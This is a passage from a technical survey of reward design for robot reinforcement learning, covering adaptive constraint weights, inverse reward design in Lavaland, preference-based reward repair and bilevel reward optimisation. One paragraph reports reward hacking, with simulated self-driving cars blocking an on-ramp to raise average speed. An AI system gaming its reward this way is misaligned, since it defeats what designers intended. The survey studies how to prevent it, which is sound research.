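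### Weights that follow the distance to a limit

A multiplier that starts at zero may need many updates to become large enough, and the robot can fall in the meantime. Falling is harmless in simulation but not for a 60-kilogram robot learning in the real world. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong, 2025) proposes a rule called ROGER that calculates the weights directly from how close the robot is to its limits.

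Let p_i be the estimated size of penalty i, such as the robot's sideways tilt, and τ_i its limit. The rule first calculates

Δ = min(1, Σ (p_i/τ_i)²)

The task reward gets a weight of 1 − Δ. The penalties share the remaining Δ in proportion to their values of (p_i/τ_i)². In the experiments, the task reward was forward speed, and the limits on roll (sideways tilt) and pitch (forward or backward tilt) were both 0.2 radians, about 11.5 degrees.

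| Roll | Pitch | Weight on speed | Weight on roll | Weight on pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.16 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.36 |

In the last row the robot gets no reward for speed, even though neither tilt has reached its limit. The estimates use both the average tilt over the last eight attempts and how much it varied. The rule also calculates separate weights for each moment in an attempt, so the weight on roll can rise in the part of each stride where the robot tends to lean.

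The researchers compared ROGER with other methods on a simulated Unitree B1, a 60-kilogram four-legged robot. They gave each method at least ten training runs of 500 attempts and chose its settings by grid search. One of the methods, CRPO, ignores the task reward while the robot is breaking a limit by more than a set tolerance.

| Method | Tilt during training | Final speed |
|---|---|---|
| Speed reward only | More than 30 degrees | 0.6 m/s |
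| Best fixed penalty | Over the limit in 3 of 25,000 steps | About 0.3 m/s |
| CRPO | Never over the limit in 25,000 steps | About 0.3 m/s |
| ROGER | Over the limit in 1 of 50,000 steps | 0.6 m/s |

ROGER was therefore as safe as the best fixed penalty and twice as fast. With a Lagrange multiplier, the robot tilted by up to about 20 degrees during training, which fits the concern about slow updates.

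ROGER's safety argument is based on the assumption that small changes to the policy have small effects on the robot's tilt, which is not true for a simulated one-legged hopper. Trained with ROGER, the hopper travelled 20% further than with its default reward and used 57% less torque, but the researchers could no longer guarantee that it wouldn't fall.

They also trained a physical B1 from scratch. In five trials of about an hour each, the robot never fell, kept its tilt under the limit and reached 0.3 metres per second. It pulled along a wheeled frame with safety ropes, which were slack and did not help it balance. In one trial, the robot began to rock after about 220 attempts. The weights shifted from speed towards roll and pitch, and the robot steadied itself over the next five attempts.

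The robot learned to take short steps and barely lift its feet. This is sensible while it is trying out random changes, because a longer stride would exceed the tilt limits more often. But once training stops and the policy is deployed, the gait may be more cautious than the robot needs.

The researchers also trained the robot to walk on gravel, on a greased board, on a field of steps and with a shifting load. The results show that the same rule and limits can support learning in different conditions, but because the robot trained in each one, they don't show that a policy learned in one condition works in another. On the steps, training failed until the researchers started from a policy that already had the robot trotting on the spot with its feet raised.

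### A teacher that sets the weights

Some helpful rewards have no natural limit. A bonus for getting closer to the goal, for instance, may be useful early in training and a distraction later. *Reward Training Wheels* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a second learning algorithm, the teacher, to choose the weights for these rewards while the robot's policy, the student, is training.

The designer divides the reward into a primary part, which always counts in full, and several auxiliary parts. The teacher is a policy trained with PPO. It takes as input the recent weights, the primary reward the student earned under them, and the amount the student earned from each auxiliary part, and it outputs a weight between 0 and 1 for each auxiliary part. Its reward is the student's primary reward, so it learns to choose weights that help the student succeed at the task.

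Wang and colleagues tried this on two tasks. In the first, a wheeled robot had to drive through narrow spaces. The primary reward was 20 for reaching the target, and the auxiliary parts concerned collisions, progress and distance from obstacles. In the second, a small off-road vehicle had to cross steep, uneven ground. The primary reward was 1,000 for reaching the target, and the auxiliary parts concerned progress, speed, stalling and excessive tilt. The table gives the success rates in simulation. The planner is a conventional method that doesn't learn from rewards.

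| Method | Narrow spaces | Off-road driving |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 82.7% | 76.7% |
| Weights fixed by an expert | 80.3% | 34.4% |
| Random changes to the weights | 76.2% | 12.2% |
| Planner | 71.0% | 53.3% |

The teacher made little difference in narrow spaces, where its lead over the expert's weights was about as large as the variation between results. Off-road, it more than doubled the success rate. The vehicle was no steadier, though, with an average pitch of 6.1 degrees compared with 5.3 under the expert's weights.

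In the off-road task, only some of the extra rewards faded, although the name suggests that they all should, as training wheels come off a bicycle. The weight on progress fell from 0.45 to 0.32, and the weight on tilt rose from 0.47 to 0.55 before falling to 0.42. But the weights on speed and on avoiding stalls both rose to 0.65.

These changes are fairly small, so it is hard to know why the teacher helped. The off-road gain could come from changing the weights at the right times, or the expert's fixed weights could have been poor. Training a student with the teacher's average weights, held fixed, would separate the two explanations, but the researchers didn't include this comparison. Random changes did badly, which shows only that changing the weights is not enough by itself.

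The physical trials covered only off-road driving, with a one-tenth-scale vehicle on a course built of rocks. The policies had trained entirely in simulation. The policy trained with the teacher reached the goal in all five attempts, compared with two for the expert's weights and one for random changes. Five attempts each are very few. If the teacher's and expert's policies were equally good, all three failures in their ten attempts would still fall to the expert's policy about one time in twelve. The vehicle also rolled less with the teacher's policy, by 4.8 degrees on average compared with 9.1, but its pitch was almost the same.

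### Choosing the weights after training

Limits and teachers both produce a policy for one trade-off. *AMOR* (Alegre, Serifi and colleagues, 2025) instead trained one policy that can follow many weightings, by giving it the weights as an input along with the robot's state. A person can then change the weights while the robot is operating and see the effect immediately.

The policy makes a robot copy recorded human movements. The reward has seven components, six for matching different aspects of the movement and one for smoothness. At the start of each training episode, the algorithm draws seven random weights that add up to 1 and uses them to score the episode. Over many episodes, the policy learns which behaviour suits which weights.

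Being able to change the weights without retraining helped when the researchers moved to a physical two-legged robot with 20 joints. In a dance, the real robot jittered more than the simulated one, so they increased the weight on smoothness, which reduced the jitter. A double pirouette needed weights that changed during the move, with a high weight on velocity at the start to build up spin and a high weight on smoothness at the end. Finding these weights took about a day of experiments on the robot. Training the policy had taken five days, so retraining it after each adjustment would have been impractical.

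Here the designer can change the weights, without further training, to deal with conditions that the simulator didn't reproduce. This is an advantage over a multiplier, which is fixed or discarded by the time the robot is deployed. However, the evidence is limited to a few movements, and a person had to notice the problem and choose the new weights.

Alegre and colleagues also trained a second policy to choose the weights at each moment, rewarding it when the movement looked like the human recordings. In simulation, the weights it chose gave an average joint error of 9.6 degrees, compared with 10.0 degrees for equal weights.

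Training a policy to handle every trade-off makes learning harder. A policy trained with ordinary PPO on equal weights learned faster and still had a somewhat higher reward at the end of the comparison. Training across all trade-offs also includes few extreme weightings. If seven weights are drawn uniformly from all the combinations that add up to 1, the chance that a given weight exceeds one half is (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 64. An operator who gives smoothness that much weight therefore relies on a small part of the training data.

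### Outdated value estimates and unstable training

PPO's critic learns to predict returns from past rewards, so its predictions become outdated when the weights change.

Suppose a robot earns 10 per step for speed, and the discount factor is 0.99, so a constant reward adds up to 100 times its value. In one state the robot will keep using 100 watts, and in another it has found a gait that uses 50.

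| Weight per watt | Return at 100 watts | Return at 50 watts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 500 | 750 | 250 |
| 0.07 | 300 | 650 | 350 |

If the weight rises from 0.05 to 0.07, a critic trained under the old weight overestimates the returns of both gaits, and it overestimates the less efficient gait's return by 100 more. It therefore understates the benefit of saving power, which the higher weight is meant to encourage.

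Predicting each component separately solves this part of the problem. For the first state, the critic would predict 1,000 for speed and 10,000 for watts. The algorithm can then calculate 1,000 − 0.07 × 10,000 = 300 as soon as the weight changes. Kim and colleagues use one network with a separate output for each cost, and Alegre and colleagues predict all seven components separately. Huang and colleagues add up the energy in recorded episodes instead of using a critic for it. The student in Reward Training Wheels receives a single combined reward, so its critic has to relearn its predictions whenever the teacher changes the weights.

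Separate predictions still go out of date as the policy changes, and a multiplier can overshoot if it changes faster than the policy can respond. Kim and colleagues chose a barrier partly because earlier work had found multipliers sensitive to their starting values and often unstable. On the humanoid BRUCE, however, Huang and colleagues found that multipliers converged more reliably than a barrier, CRPO or penalties above the limit. They used only two limits, and training became less stable when they added more. They suggest that a humanoid has far fewer acceptable ways of walking than a four-legged robot, so adding many limits may rule out almost all of them.

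The new methods can also fail if their settings are poorly chosen. When Panchal and colleagues started cancelling reward at 50% of a limit instead of 70%, training collapsed, and the upper-body joints exceeded their acceleration limit in 3.5% of steps, up from 0.1%. For BRUCE, a barrier of strength 1 failed to enforce the energy limit, while one of strength 10 made the robot's behaviour so conservative that its episodes became shorter. Kim and colleagues, however, found that one pair of barrier settings worked for all seven of their robots.

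Total reward also becomes an even poorer measure of progress, since it can rise just because λ has fallen.

### What the designer still sets

Limits are easier to choose than weights when they come from a motor's data sheet or a battery's capacity, but many don't. Huang and colleagues found their energy limits by trying a series of values. Each search took about four hours, and they needed different limits for different walking speeds. Panchal and colleagues set their limits from the measured joint movements of a policy that could already walk, so they needed a reasonable policy first.

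A limit can also become impossible to meet. Suppose the robot with the 100-watt limit has to carry a load so heavy that walking takes at least 120 watts. The multiplier then rises by 0.02 at each update. With a speed reward of 10 per step, standing still becomes the better choice once λ passes 10/120, or about 0.083, which takes two updates from 0.06. The robot then stops, its power drops, the multiplier falls and walking becomes the better choice again. More training won't end this cycle, so the designer has to recognise that the limit is the problem.

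The designer must also choose the primary objective. In Reward Training Wheels, the teacher takes the primary reward as given. If that reward were a faulty proxy, like the reward model that gave credit for opening the wrong drawer, the teacher would look for weights that make the robot better at exploiting it. Chane-Sane and colleagues showed that even the main task can be expressed as a limit instead of a reward. They replaced the reward for tracking velocity with a maximum velocity error, and the robot's success on the obstacles rose from 79% to 91%. The robot also exceeded its torque limit about three times as often, so the designer still has to decide whether success on the obstacles matters more than staying within the torque limit.

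None of these methods adds a missing component. If the reward has no term for wet floors, no multiplier will rise when the robot slips on one. The designer also still chooses the components' formulas and basic scales. Alegre and colleagues had to scale the terms inside each component before they could let anyone adjust seven weights freely. The scale for changes in action was 0.00001 for their simulated humanoid and 1.5 for the physical robot.

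## Treating the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants

Methods that adjust the weights during training still take the designer's main objective as given, even though the designer has checked it only in the training environments. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should instead treat its written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, valid only in the environments the reward was written for.

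In one example, an engineer writes a reward for reaching a target quickly and keeping to dirt paths rather than grass where possible. The engineer doesn't think of lava, so the reward has no penalty for it, and a robot that takes the reward literally drives straight across any lava it meets. But there was no lava in training, so a reward with a lava penalty would have produced the same behaviour there. The missing penalty is therefore no evidence that the engineer doesn't mind lava.

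### A model of the designer

To learn anything from a written reward, the robot needs a model of how designers choose one. Let w* be the weights that describe what the designer really wants, w̃ the weights the designer wrote, and M the training environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that

P(w̃ | w*, M) ∝ exp(β · E[w* · φ(ξ)])

Here ξ is the path the robot takes in M when it optimises the written weights, φ(ξ) lists that path's feature values, and w* · φ(ξ) is the path's true return. Designers are therefore more likely to write a reward that leads to good behaviour in training. The number β describes how reliable they are. If β is 0, they choose at random, and if it is very large, they almost always choose the best reward available.

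Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible w* once the designer has written w̃:

P(w* | w̃, M) ∝ P(w*) · exp(β w* · φ̃) / Z(w*)

The prior P(w*) describes how plausible w* was beforehand, and φ̃ gives the average feature values of the robot's path in training. The normalising constant Z(w*) sums exp(β × true return) over all the rewards the designer could have written.

Suppose the robot can reach its target in 6 steps by crossing 4 cells of grass, or in 10 steps on dirt, and each step subtracts 1 from the reward. The designer can write either a reward that leads the robot across the grass or one that keeps it on dirt, and writes the second. The table compares two possibilities for what the designer wants, with β = 0.5.

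| True cost of grass | True return across grass | True return on dirt | Probability of writing the dirt reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 per cell | −18 | −10 | 98% |
| 0 | −6 | −10 | 12% |

If the two possibilities were equally likely at first, the probability that the designer dislikes grass rises to 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.12), or about 89%.

This result depends entirely on the normalising constant. The dirt route has a true return of −10 in both rows, so exp(β w* · φ̃) is the same for both, and the rows differ only in the comparison with the other reward. People interpret speech in a similar way. If someone says some of the apples are red, listeners assume that not all are, because the speaker could have said "all".

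Neither route crosses lava, so a weight on lava would not change any number in the table. If the prior treats the lava weight as independent of the others, the designer's written reward does not change the probabilities for the lava weight.

The normalising constant is hard to compute because a real designer can choose from infinitely many rewards. Each term in the sum also requires solving a planning problem to work out how the robot would behave under that reward. Even with only five weights and ten possible values for each, there would be 100,000 planning problems.

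Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two ways to approximate the sum over all possible rewards. One sums over a random sample of rewards. The other sums over all possible paths in the training environment, which amounts to pretending that the designer demonstrated the robot's training path β times and inferring a reward from those demonstrations.

### Planning for the worst plausible reward

The inference produces a sample of possible reward weights. If the robot maximised its average return over the sample, it would ignore the uncertainty, because maximising the average return is the same as planning with the average weights. For example, if the sampled weights on lava are −10, 0 and 10, their average is 0, and the robot drives across the lava.

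*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the difference in a small grid world with one tile of unknown reward. Under the average reward, crossing the tile was worth 8.0 and going round it 5.2, so the agent crossed. Subtracting two standard deviations from the average reward lowered the value of crossing to 2.7, and the agent went round.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a worst case instead. The robot looks for the path whose lowest return under any of the sampled weights is as high as possible:

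ξ* = arg max over ξ of (min over i of wᵢ · φ(ξ))

A more cautious version takes the minimum separately at each step. Suppose a shortcut crosses one cell of lava and one of ice, both new to the robot. One sampled reward function gives lava −5 and ice +5, and another gives the reverse. Over the whole path, the two cells cancel out under either sample, so the shortcut looks harmless. The step-by-step version counts each cell as −5, for a total of −10. This version was much more robust in the researchers' tests. They suggest this is because it needs only one pessimistic sample for each terrain, while the whole-path version needs a single sample that is pessimistic about every terrain.

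A worst case also depends on where the designer puts the zero of the reward scale. Suppose route A's return is 2 higher than route B's under one sample and 1 lower under another. The table shows each route's return relative to B, then relative to A.

| | First sample | Second sample | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, measured from B | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| B, measured from B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, measured from A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
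| B, measured from A | −2 | 1 | −2 |

The robot chooses whichever of A and B is the zero point, even though the samples are the same. The zero of a feature is usually arbitrary, so the designer has to choose a meaningful reference point.

If the reference is the robot's starting position, the robot tends to stay put when it is very unsure, whereas if the reference is the average feature values from training, it tries to behave as it did in training. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tried comparing each path with all the other available paths under the same weights. The training average worked best, probably because their test maps were similar to the training map apart from the new terrain.

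### Lavaland

They tested the method in Lavaland, a simulated grid where a robot must reach a target. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava.

In the simplest version, the robot had a separate feature for each terrain, including lava. The researchers picked the weights in the written reward at random, and the weight on lava had no effect in training. A robot that optimised the written reward as it stood often drove through lava in the test maps, while a robot that combined the inference with worst-case planning avoided it.

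In another version, the robot had two sensors, each with its own features for dirt, grass and target. The sensors always agreed in training, but in the test maps lava looked like grass to one and like a target to the other. The literal robot could mistake a nearby lava cell for its goal. The cautious robot went onto lava less often because it preferred targets on which both sensors agreed.

Worst-case planning works only if the robot has a safe alternative. In the earlier delivery robot example, each route through the new building scored 8 under one set of weights and 5 under the other. Both have a worst case of 5, so worst-case planning doesn't favour either. If there were also a grey walkway with features (5, 3, 3), it would score 8 under both sets of weights, and the robot would take it.

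The harder version of Lavaland had no lava feature. The robot observed each cell as 50 numbers, drawn from a different distribution for each terrain. The intended reward was 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and the researchers tried two ways of turning the numbers into a reward. One fitted a weighted sum of the 50 numbers to 1,000 examples of the three known terrains. With this reward, the inference still helped the robot avoid lava, because weights that penalise lava's unusual numbers fit the training behaviour as well as the written weights do.

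The other way was to train a classifier that labels each cell as dirt, grass or target, and to put the weights on its labels. Every method did much worse here. The classifier had to give lava one of the three known labels, so there was a fair chance it would label at least one lava cell as a target. The inference also became harder, because the robot's training path now depended on the labels instead of a simple weighted sum of the raw numbers. This version is closest to the researchers' original example, in which an engineer trains a perception system to recognise grass and dirt, then writes a reward based on its output.

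Lavaland tests the reward under conditions that were missing from training. But formulas stood in for the designers, and the researchers measured only the share of runs that touched lava. A robot that never moved would have had a perfect score, so the results don't show how much the caution hurt the robot's performance.

### A separate reward for each environment

The same inference can make rewards easier to write. A designer with several training environments normally looks for one reward that works in all of them, and a change that fixes one environment often breaks another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a different reward for each environment. They treat each one as separate evidence about w*:

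P(w* | w̃₁, …, w̃_N) ∝ P(w*) · P(w̃₁ | w*, M₁) · … · P(w̃_N | w*, M_N)

The rewards don't have to agree with each other. One environment might contain only dirt and grass, so the designer only has to get that trade-off right, and another might contain only dirt and gravel. Together, the two rewards narrow down all three weights. The robot then plans with the average of the inferred weights and doesn't plan for the worst case.

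Ratner and colleagues tested this on people recruited online. In one study, 30 participants used sliders to set the reward weights for a robot in five grid worlds. In another, 60 did the same for a simulated seven-joint arm that had to move around a person, a vase and a table. Each participant saw the path that a hidden true reward produced and tried to reproduce it, once with a separate reward for each environment and once with a single reward for all of them. The researchers then measured regret, the true return the robot lost compared with the best possible path. For the grid worlds, they measured it in 100 new environments.

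Across the two studies, designing the rewards separately took 51.4% less time on average and led to 69.8% less regret. Participants also found it easier. The researchers checked whether the inference alone explained the improvement by applying it to the single rewards too. This lowered regret, but the separate rewards still did better.

The advantage was smaller in three further grid-world studies, each with 80 participants and a wider range of environments. In these studies, separate design took 25.7% less time and led to 43.6% less regret on average. Separate design helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five terrains. Both methods were easy with only two terrains, while with all five the designer had to balance every weight each time, so dividing the problem didn't simplify it. The time saving was clear with five environments but not with three, seven or nine.

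In the easiest environments, where many different rewards led to the right path, participants finished sooner, but their answers gave less information about the true weights and regret in new environments was higher.

These studies tested new arrangements of familiar features, so they don't show how well the inferred rewards work when a robot meets an unfamiliar feature, such as lava. Participants were also shown the right path, whereas a real designer has to decide what the robot should do.

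### Asking about second-best behaviour

A finished reward mostly reveals which behaviour the designer considers best in training. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) uses a flight-booking program to explain why this may not be enough. A customer wants cheap flights but would pay extra to avoid layovers and overnight travel. In training, the best choice is a $7 nonstop flight, and a reward that penalises price and layovers selects it. The customer doesn't notice that the reward has no penalty for overnight flights, and the program later books one.

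The program could have found this out by asking the customer to choose between two rewards, one that selects a $6 overnight flight and one that selects an $8 daytime flight. Neither flight is the best available, but choosing the $8 one would show that the customer dislikes overnight travel.

Comparisons like this can reveal much more than a single final choice. If there are ten possible rewards and the designer never makes a mistake, choosing the best one has ten possible outcomes, while comparing them in pairs can reveal the full ranking, which has 10!, or about 3.6 million.

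Mindermann and colleagues choose the question that should reveal the most about w*. They score each question by how uncertain the designer's answer is given what is known so far, minus how uncertain it would be if w* were also known. The best question is therefore one that the designer would find easy but whose answer is hard to predict. They also tried questions in which the designer adjusts one or a few weights while the program holds the rest fixed.

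The researchers tested this in simulation with 20 features, using the flight problem and a 10 × 10 grid where the robot has to approach some objects and avoid others. Asking questions with only a few options outperformed ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five answers, even when the program chose the questions at random. Choosing the questions carefully reduced regret further and often recovered the true reward. To save time, the researchers computed the robot's behaviour under a pool of 100 rewards beforehand, so the program needed no new planning to choose among those rewards or interpret the answers.

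The test environments again contained new arrangements of familiar features. The simulated designers also made mistakes in exactly the way the inference assumed, with the same value of β, which real people wouldn't do. Because every question is about the training environment, this method would not have revealed the lava penalty either.

### Proposing new environments

He and Dragan address that problem with a program that proposes a new environment after each reward the designer writes and prompts the designer to revise it. The program chooses the environment where the revision should narrow down the possible weights the most.

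They tested this with 14 robotics experts from their own institution, who designed driving rewards over four rounds. The researchers scored the resulting behaviour against seven criteria, including collisions, stopping and leaving the road. Rewards designed with the program's proposals led to fewer violations in new road scenes than rewards designed with random scenes or scenes that looked difficult.

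If a company only searched for scenes in which the car violates these criteria, it would miss some behaviour that the designer would want to fix. Some of the scenes that the experts rated as the clearest failures involved no violations. In several of them, the car narrowly missed another vehicle.

Designers can also respond to a new scene by adding a feature. The program then repeats the inference over all the earlier rewards with the longer list of weights. This could repair a reward that lacked a lava feature, but only if the simulator could produce lava. He and Dragan warn that the robot can still fail in ways nobody anticipated if its working environment is very different from anything in the development set.

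### The cost of caution

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a more basic problem with worst-case planning. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid good things, such as a pot of gold, as well as dangers, such as lava.

How far the robot will go to avoid unfamiliar terrain depends on the prior. If each step has a reward of −1 and the prior allows weights from −10 to 10 for an unknown terrain, the robot might take a detour of up to ten steps to avoid one cell of harmless carpet. If the prior allows weights from −100 to 100, the detour might be up to a hundred steps. The designer can't use the training environment to choose between these priors, because it contains no unknown terrain. Drawing more samples also makes the robot more cautious, since the worst of a thousand samples is usually worse than the worst of ten.

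The inference also works only if the true reward is among the possibilities it considers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a reward that is a weighted sum of each cell's red, green and blue values. Such a sum is unlikely to match how the designer values dirt, grass, targets and lava. In the earlier wet corridor example, the reward had no feature for wet floor, so the robot would have no reason to be cautious there.

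Inverse reward design also assumes that the written reward works well in training. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, point out that this is false for the faulty rewards they study. In one example, a designer who wants traffic to flow freely rewards a high average speed, and the self-driving cars learn to block the on-ramp so that no other vehicles can join the motorway. Inverse reward design with a high β would treat the blocked ramp as evidence of what the designer wants.

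Designers' mistakes also follow patterns, which the model doesn't account for. Someone who judges each state separately, as most of Booth and colleagues' participants did, is likely to do so in every environment, so collecting more rewards from the same person wouldn't average out the mistake.

Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, go further and argue that there may be no single true reward to infer. Suppose one switch takes a robot to a safe state and another to an unsafe one, and the designer has confused the two. No reward can then both look right to the designer and make the robot press the safe switch. They propose inferring which states the designer expects the robot to visit or avoid, and asking the designer when these are unclear.

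The example depends on attaching the reward to pressing a switch. If the designer instead rewarded reaching the safe state, as the rewards in Lavaland do, the same reward would be right whichever switch led there. Mechergui and Sreedharan also compared their method with inverse reward design in grid worlds where the designer misunderstood the layout. Their version of inverse reward design violated about one to six of the designer's expectations per problem on average. But they had replaced its inference over rewards with a simpler rule, so the result is weak evidence about the original method.

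### From planned paths to learned policies

No work from 2025 or 2026 seems to have applied the full method, which infers possible rewards and then plans for the worst case, to a robot policy trained by reinforcement learning. Computing time is part of the reason. If each sampled reward needed a three-hour training run, as the Go1's did, 100 samples would take twelve and a half days on one graphics card, which is manageable. But He and Dragan's method has to predict the robot's behaviour under every sampled reward in every candidate environment. With 100 of each and a separate training run for every pair, one round of questions would take more than three years. They describe combining their approach efficiently with reinforcement learning as an open problem.

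Even with faster computers, engineers would have to anticipate a hazard like lava to make a trained policy cautious about it. The robot in Lavaland plans its path after it receives the map showing the lava, so its uncertainty about the reward can affect the plan. A trained policy like the Go1's runs without the reward, so engineers would have to train it beforehand on the worst-case reward, in simulations that contain lava or something similar.

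Much recent work on automating reward design instead searches for a better reward to optimise. The methods compared in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* generate many candidate rewards, train policies on them and keep the rewards that produce the best results. They don't track which parts of a reward the training environment left untested.

Some recent methods do keep the idea that a written reward is imperfect evidence. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, add a learned correction to the written reward:

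r(s, a) = r₀(s, a) + r′(s, a, r₀)

Here r₀ is the written reward and r′ is a neural network trained on comparisons between short clips of behaviour. Cao and colleagues derive this from a prior centred on the written reward. However, the prior has the same spread everywhere, so uncertainty is no higher for untested terrain than for tested terrain. The method also looks for the single most probable reward and doesn't plan for a range of possible ones.

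The method produced policies that worked on a physical robot. Cao and colleagues trained a Franka arm in simulation to pick up a block and move it to a goal, with a written reward that depended only on the distance between the hand and the block. After 800,000 training steps, the real arm succeeded in 95% of attempts, while a method that learned the whole reward from comparisons never succeeded. On a simpler pushing task, the two methods succeeded in 95% and 90% of attempts, respectively. A formula for the true reward generated the comparisons in these experiments, but five volunteers also trained a simulated arm to open a window, with similar benefits. The physical tests show that the policies transfer from simulation to a real arm on the same tasks, but they didn't include unfamiliar objects or conditions.

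Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also learn a correction to a written reward, but they concentrate on behaviour that the reward overvalues. Their method compares the current policy with a reference policy, which need not be a good one. If a person prefers a path that the written reward scores lower, the method mainly reduces the rejected path's reward and leaves the preferred path's reward alone. With the same number of preference comparisons, it matched or beat every alternative they tried on four simulated problems (traffic, pandemic rules, insulin doses and a small grid world). The preferences were also simulated, and none of the problems involved a physical robot.

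They also tested whether the repaired rewards still worked for training new policies. Retraining from different random starting points gave reliable results. Training for longer gave the same or better results in the traffic and pandemic problems, but in the insulin problem the policy eventually got worse.

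## Choosing a reward by the policy it produces

Another way to judge a reward is to train a policy on it and measure how well that policy does on the true objective. Bilevel optimisation turns this into a search at two levels. The inner level trains a policy on a candidate reward, and the outer level changes the reward so that the next trained policy scores higher. If ν stands for the adjustable numbers in the reward, such as its weights, and θ for the policy's parameters, the problem is to

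maximise F(θ*(ν)) over ν, where θ*(ν) maximises J(θ, ν) over θ

Here J is the return under the training reward and F is the true objective. This is the formal reward design problem with a list of numbers in place of the reward function. It joins reward design to policy training because the result of training determines how the reward changes.

### Why the true objective can be a poor training reward

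Even when the designer can measure the true objective, an agent trained on a different reward can score higher on that objective. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) showed this in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, using the original version of Hungry Thirsty, the grid world from the study by Booth and colleagues. The agent scores only for not being hungry, but it can't eat while it is thirsty. It learned by Q-learning over a single life of 75,000 steps, with food and water in corners that changed from one life to the next. The researchers tried 3,240 rewards and averaged the results over many lives.

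| State | True objective | Best training reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | 1.0 |
| Neither | 1 | 0.5 |

The best reward for a hungry agent penalises thirst, even though the true objective doesn't. An agent rewarded only for eating has to learn from its meals that a drink many steps earlier made them possible, while a thirst penalty gives it a reason to drink straight away. Every reward that beat the best hunger-only reward penalised thirst, and results peaked at a penalty of 0.04. Some rewards favoured not being thirsty so strongly that the agent didn't eat often enough.

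The benefit comes from the agent's limitations. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) simulated a bird looking for worms at the ends of three corridors. The bird planned a fixed number of steps ahead, and a worm could be up to eight steps away. Its reward combined a value for eating with an adjustable bonus for actions it hadn't taken recently in the same place. When the bird could plan only a few steps ahead, the best bonus made it search the corridors systematically. In some cases it then did as well as a bird that planned two steps further and was rewarded only for eating. With eight or more steps of planning, the bonus no longer helped, because the bird could always find a route to the worm. It didn't help with zero steps either, because the bird then moved at random whatever its reward.

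### How the trained policy responds to the reward

Singh and colleagues could try thousands of rewards because their grid world was tiny. A robot's reward may have 19 weights and need hours of training per candidate, so it would help to know which way to change all the weights at once. The gradient of F with respect to ν gives this direction. But changing the reward has no effect on F while the policy stays the same. It affects F only by changing the policy that training produces, so the gradient has two factors:

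dF/dν = (dF/dθ) · (dθ*/dν)

The first factor is an ordinary policy gradient on the true objective. The second describes how the trained policy shifts when the reward changes. It is possible to calculate this without training again. Once training has finished, no small change to the policy raises the return, so

∂J/∂θ = 0 at θ = θ*(ν)

This stays true for every ν, so the derivative of the left-hand side with respect to ν is also zero. Writing J_θθ for the second derivatives of J with respect to the policy's parameters, and J_θν for the derivatives with respect to one policy parameter and one reward parameter,

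J_θθ · dθ*/dν + J_θν = 0, and so dθ*/dν = −J_θθ⁻¹ · J_θν

J_θν measures how strongly a change in the reward pushes on the policy. J_θθ, the Hessian, measures how sharply the return falls as the policy moves away from the trained one. If the return falls sharply, a change in the reward moves the policy only a little.

Suppose a robot's policy is a single number θ, its walking speed. The reward pays ν for each unit of speed and subtracts θ²/2 for effort, while the designer wants a speed of exactly 3:

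J = νθ − θ²/2

F = −(θ − 3)²/2

Training stops where ν − θ = 0, so the trained robot walks at speed θ = ν. The formula also gives dθ*/dν = 1, since J_θθ = −1 and J_θν = 1. The outer gradient is therefore (3 − θ) · 1 = 3 − ν. If ν starts at 1, the gradient is 2, and moving ν by half the gradient each time takes it to 2, then 2.5, then 2.75, converging to 3.

At ν = 3, the training reward equals the true objective plus a constant of 4.5. The search recovers the true objective because this learner has no limitations. If the training budget ran out when the robot had reached half its final speed, θ would be ν/2 and the best ν would be 6. Someone who later trained longer on that reward would get a robot that walks at 6, twice the intended speed.

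### Avoiding the Hessian

The main obstacle for real policies is the Hessian, which the formula requires inverting. The Go1 policy of Affonso and colleagues has roughly 40,000 parameters, so its Hessian has about 1.6 billion entries. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) approximates the inverse by a series, much as 1 + x + x² + … approximates 1/(1 − x) when x is small. Each term requires only the product of the Hessian and a vector, which standard software can compute without storing the matrix.

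In BARFI, the designer supplies a primary reward that defines success and a bonus that may or may not help. The training reward combines the two using learned weights and adds a third, learned term. The outer score is the return from the primary reward minus a small penalty on the discount factor. This penalty favours rewards that give quick feedback.

One test used CartPole, where a cart has to balance a pole, and added a bonus for copying a policy known to be bad. Simply adding the bonus to the primary reward gave an average score of 9, while BARFI scored 476. With a bonus for copying a good policy, simple addition scored 499 and BARFI 487, so the protection against bad bonuses slightly lowered the score. Another test used Half-Cheetah, the simulated runner, and made the penalty on motor effort four times larger. Ordinary training then made no progress, but the runner still learned to run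 with BARFI.

Gupta and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough reward can cancel certain errors in the learning algorithm, such as the bias from a common shortcut in handling discounts. This helps the algorithm being used, but it also tailors the reward to that algorithm's errors.

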